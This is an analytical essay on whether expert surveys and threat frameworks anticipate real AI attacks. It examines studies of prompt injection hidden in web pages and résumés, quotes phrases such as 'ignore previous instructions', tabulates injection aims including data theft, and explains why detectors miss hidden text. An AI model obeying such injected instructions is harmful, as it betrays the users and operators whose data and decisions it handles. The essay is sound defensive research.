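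Respondents could not choose prompt injection because it was not on the survey's list. By 2026 it was first in OWASP's ranking for language models, and poisoning was fifth. Some recent papers still repeat the older order. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, writes that practitioners are most concerned about poisoning and model theft, but her paper is a literature review that takes this claim from earlier work, so it isn't evidence of what practitioners feared in 2025.

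Mirsky and Demontis (2021) studied a different danger, attackers who use AI against organisations. They collected 33 ways of doing so from the literature and asked people in industry and academia to rank them. The later version, *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, 2022), lists 32 and adds respondents from government. According to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), the three highest-ranked categories were exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a flaw), social engineering (tricking people) and information gathering. The researchers also concluded that AI was not yet mature enough for agents to carry out attacks without human help.

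The ranking has held up fairly well. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, describes state-sponsored groups exploring the use of AI to survey their targets, and AI systems that had found and exploited flaws in real open-source software. According to the next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI developers were increasingly reporting that attackers used their models. The conclusion about agents was reasonable in 2021, but the OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal shows that it is now out of date.

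Practitioners have found it harder to predict when a threat will appear. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites a poll at the security conference Black Hat in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. At the time, the only publicly known cases were experiments by well-meaning researchers. Seven years later, the *International AI Safety Report* still described attackers as "beginning to use" general-purpose AI.

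The poll's forecast therefore looks several years too early, but nobody can check it properly because attackers may have used narrower kinds of AI unnoticed. A phishing email, for example, can look the same whether a person or a program wrote it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that incident reports and threat intelligence are rarely enough to attribute a trend to AI with confidence.

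### Instructions hidden on web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They collected phrases from known attacks, such as "ignore previous instructions", and varied the wording to produce 3,963 search terms.

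The search produced 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The researchers grouped similar matches and reviewed the groups. When the purpose of the text was unclear, they opened the page in a browser. They accepted 12,075 matches as genuine. These were on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

The researchers found another 3,312 instances through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387. These can't be used to estimate prevalence, because the researchers searched for pages that contained the phrases and don't know how many pages lacked them. The rate in Common Crawl alone was about one page in 124,000, or one host in 87,000. The paper calls injection "widespread", and it does appear on a variety of sites, but only on a very small share of pages.

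The researchers also sorted the 15,387 instances by apparent aim. Some had more than one:

| Apparent aim | Instances | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Return a series of random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Identify bots | 3,096 | If you are an AI, include a certain word in your answer |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Ignore previous instructions and do something else |
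| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system's standing instructions |

Site operators wrote 81% of the instances in Common Crawl, mainly to target programs that collect web content. Many of these operators were trying to keep AI systems away. The email attack on the online shop's assistant belongs in the last row, and most of the 15,387 instances are not evidence for that threat.

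To test whether the instructions worked, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different ones and asked 13 language models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, from plain text to the server's full response, for 5,200 runs in total. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small models followed the instructions most often, in 8% of runs with plain text, probably because that format removes the signs that the text was hidden. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

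Some of the apparent resistance was due to errors. When models received a page's full code or the server's full response, between a fifth and a quarter of the runs failed, mainly because the input was too long. The experiment also tested only summaries, so it can't show what an agent with access to email or a database would do.

The average rate of injected instructions on the web is a poor guide to the risk of a targeted attack on the shop. If the shop's assistant read a million pages a year, chosen at random from the archive, it would come across about eight with injected instructions. If it obeyed 1.6% of them, it would do so about once every eight years, and might only produce some random numbers. But assistants don't choose pages at random, and an attacker who wants addresses from the shop needs only one page that the assistant is sure to read, such as a courier's tracking page.

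Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. The phrases they searched for would miss disguised instructions, most other languages and text inside images. Common Crawl also omits most pages that require a login, and a site can show an injection to AI agents and a harmless page to ordinary visitors. The lower bound covers injections of all kinds, so it doesn't establish that at least 15,387 people were trying to do harm.

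Google published its own search of Common Crawl in the same month, April 2026, in a post titled *AI threats in the wild*. Google also searched for known phrases first, then used its language model Gemini to judge the purpose of each match, and people checked the results. The search found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to deter AI agents. A few instructions tried to steal data or delete files, but most of these seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google didn't find significant numbers of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

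Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the post doesn't give the number of cases. An increase from 25 to 33 could easily be chance, unlike one from 1,000 to 1,320. The archive's monthly releases also vary between two and three billion pages, so a larger release could contain more malicious pages even if their share of the web stayed the same.

The news coverage was less cautious. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. A practitioner who read this and then called the threat realistic in a survey would be repeating the findings of the same searches without their caveats.

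### Hidden text in résumés

Prompt injection is more common where people have something to gain from it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés that the recruitment company hireEZ collected between 2019 and 2025. Their program looked for text that people can't see, such as white letters on a white background, and a language model then judged whether the applicant had hidden it to manipulate screening. The program flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

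More than 90% of the résumés counted as prompt injection contained no instructions, only hidden skills, work experience or phrases copied from job advertisements. Some applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before companies commonly used language models to screen résumés, because hidden keywords can also fool an ordinary keyword search. The published percentages imply that only about 140 résumés contained instructions such as "Hire Me". Counting only those as prompt injection lowers the rate from one résumé in 100 to about one in 1,400.

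Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a lower bound, but manual checks suggested that 14% of their program's flags were wrong. They also ran a second detector on 62,029 of the résumés. Together, the two detectors found about 724 genuine cases (1.2%), slightly fewer than the 793 résumés the first had flagged by itself. The researchers then checked 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged and found no hidden text. A sample of 100 is too small to rule out a missed rate of 3%, so the true share among the 62,029 could plausibly be as high as 4%.

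In the older of the two collections, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The paper's abstract mentions only an increase over the past one to two years.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity, including OWASP's decision to rank prompt injection first, caused the rise in 2024, but they didn't test this. If they are right, applicants got the idea for some of the attacks from the experts' list, and those attacks now seem to confirm the list. A match between a framework and later attacks would then be weaker evidence that the experts had foreseen the attacks.

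The study can't show whether hidden text got anyone a job, because the data didn't include hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to attack live systems. In controlled experiments described in *ResumeShield* (2026), injected self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed when many did.

### Attempts that reach a system and attempts that succeed

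The web and résumé studies mainly counted the injection attempts present in web pages and résumés. An attempt reaches a system only if the injected text enters the model's input, and it succeeds only if the model then does what the attacker wanted.

| Count | Web pages | Résumés | Who could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts present | About 1 page in 124,000 | About 1 in 100, or 1 in 1,400 with instructions | Anyone who can search the pages or files |
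| Attempts that reach a model | Not measured | Not measured | The system's operator, from records of the model's input |
| Attempts that succeed | 1.6% of laboratory runs | Not measured | The operator, by checking what the model did |

Many attempts never reach a model. About half of the web injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page but a browser doesn't display. An assistant that receives only the page's text won't receive them. Résumé software often sorts a document into fields such as education and skills before scoring it, and it may discard a sentence that fits none of them. A falsely claimed skill is more likely to get through because it looks like the information the software is designed to extract.

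Practitioners can best judge how many attempts reach their own systems. If the shop's engineers keep copies of the emails the assistant has processed, they can search all of them, but they can't count hostile pages across the web. To find out whether an attempt succeeded, they also need to check the assistant's replies and actions. For a résumé with hidden text, an engineer could compare its scores with and without that text.

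Even an engineer with complete records may miss most manipulation attempts. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two of the detectors were designed to recognise commands, which most of the hidden text lacked, and they caught only five and seven of the 100. The third caught 87 but also flagged nearly every résumé without hidden text. An engineer who relied on either of the first two could honestly report in a survey that manipulation was very rare.

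### What incident records leave out

Incident databases should be a better source for successful attacks, because their entries usually describe something that went wrong. But an attack gets into one only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an attack and makes it public. Journalists look for stories that readers will understand, so they are more likely to cover a chatbot's insults than a slightly inaccurate fraud filter. AI developers can report how people misuse their models, but they also decide which cases to publish.

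Security companies can see attacks that journalists can't. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, published examples of web injections found in the company's internet traffic data. The company also sells protection against the threats it describes. The examples show that the attacks exist, but Khodayari and colleagues point out that neither this report nor Google's report estimates how common they are. Unit 42's article begins with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in it. Someone searching carelessly for text addressed to AI could count that notice as another injection.

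Records are also poor evidence about an attacker's methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues criticised researchers for assuming that attackers calculate the best way to fool a model. A gradient describes how a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, and calculating it normally requires access to the inside of the model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who calculated gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) still cited their paper to say that no such attack on a network intrusion detection system was known.

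The missing cases are a good reason to doubt that such attacks are common, but a security team that finds an altered file usually can't tell whether the attacker used gradients to choose the alterations. Attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could try random changes and keep whichever worked best. A framework's claim that attackers evade malware scanners could therefore be correct even if the published method is unrealistic.

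The résumés provide more direct evidence, because mathematically optimised instructions often look like gibberish. Zhang and colleagues found no such instructions, but their program was designed to ignore hidden text that seemed accidental, and the language model that judged this might have mistaken gibberish for a file-conversion error.

### Whether an incident could fail to fit a framework

Authors can test a framework by checking whether recorded incidents fit its categories. In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Hernan Huwyler sorted 133 cases reported to the AI Incident Database between May and November 2025 into nine categories, and every case fitted.

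Huwyler's categories are so broad that it is hard to imagine an AI incident that wouldn't fit one of them. Huwyler put 81 cases under "misuse", which covers any unintended, unethical or malicious use of AI, and 36 under "unreliable outputs", which covers false or illogical answers. Most news stories about AI causing harm involve either a person who used it badly or a system that got something wrong. The paper doesn't describe a rule for rejecting a case or mention a second person who sorted the cases independently.

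The paper also reports the test inconsistently. The methods section lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures, but the results section puts misuse first and describes the count for biases as low. Huwyler thinks biases are probably undercounted because companies often don't disclose such failures.

In August 2026, Willison classified an attack involving a coding agent as prompt injection (Willison, 2026). A reader objected that the agent had never followed malicious instructions from the website. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack" instead, because the exploit came from the environment the agent was working in. The reader could notice the mismatch because prompt injection is a narrow category. The attack would probably have fit a broader category such as "misuse", and would then have been counted as further support for the taxonomy.

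Huwyler could make the test harder by using his 50 or so specific threats instead of the nine broad categories. He could settle the definitions, wait for new incidents, and ask two people who hadn't worked on the taxonomy to classify the incidents independently, with "none of these" as an option. If they often disagreed, the definitions would be too vague, even if both people had matched every incident to a threat.

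The counts allow a rough comparison with practitioners' fears. Poisoning, the threat that the 28 organisations chose most often in 2020, is one of six categories that together account for only nine of the 133 incidents, so it makes up at most 7% of them. Supply-chain attacks, which no organisation chose, account for seven incidents, or about 5%. Misuse and unreliable outputs make up the other 117. This doesn't prove that the organisations were wrong, since they were asked about damage and a poisoned model may never make the news. The large count for misuse also doesn't show that practitioners should have feared prompt injection more, because Huwyler's misuse category combines prompt injection with deepfakes and disinformation.

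### When experts see a threat before it appears in the data

The strongest defence of practitioners' opinions is that records can't count a new kind of attack until it has happened and somebody has recognised it. OWASP makes a version of this argument for its older Top Ten, which covers web applications. Researchers need time to discover a weakness, and toolmakers need more time to build tests for it, so years can pass before it shows up in test data.

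OWASP chose eight of the ten categories in its 2021 Top 10 from test data and the other two from a survey of practitioners. The survey's first choice was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker can't reach directly. The weakness was fairly rare in the test data, but in 2019 an attacker had used it to steal information about roughly 100 million people from the American bank Capital One. The practitioners gave this one serious case more weight than an average would have, rather than predicting an unknown attack.

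This method shows readers which categories depend on opinion. OWASP's 2026 list for language models instead blends practitioners' votes with incidents, so a reader can't tell from an entry's position which of the two put it there. If the two sources disagree, publishing both rankings is more informative.

Prompt injection is a good example of a threat that experts warned about early. OWASP ranked it first in its original list for language models in August 2023, more than two years before the web and résumé studies appeared. A company that waited for those studies before adding protection could have spent that time connecting unprotected assistants to its email and databases. Here too, the experts had evidence. Anyone could type an instruction into a chatbot and see whether it obeyed, and people had manipulated Microsoft's Bing Chat this way early in 2023. The experts were judging whether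 an attack would work, which they could test in minutes, while most of the organisations that feared poisoning in 2020 had no such test.

One correct warning doesn't show that experts are generally good at predicting threats. People remember the experts who ranked prompt injection first more readily than the 62% at Black Hat who expected attacks using AI within a year. To judge how well experts foresee threats, researchers need to record warnings before the outcome is known, then count how many didn't come true.

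Practitioners could make their warnings easier to check by predicting a specific measurement. For example, a panel that expects attackers to turn from disruption to theft could predict how many data-theft instructions Khodayari's search would find if repeated in October 2027. The first search found 13. If the panel predicts several hundred and the second search finds 15, either the panel was wrong or attackers have learned to avoid the phrases the search looks for. The panel should therefore say in advance what other evidence, such as companies' records of what reached their models, would show which explanation is right.
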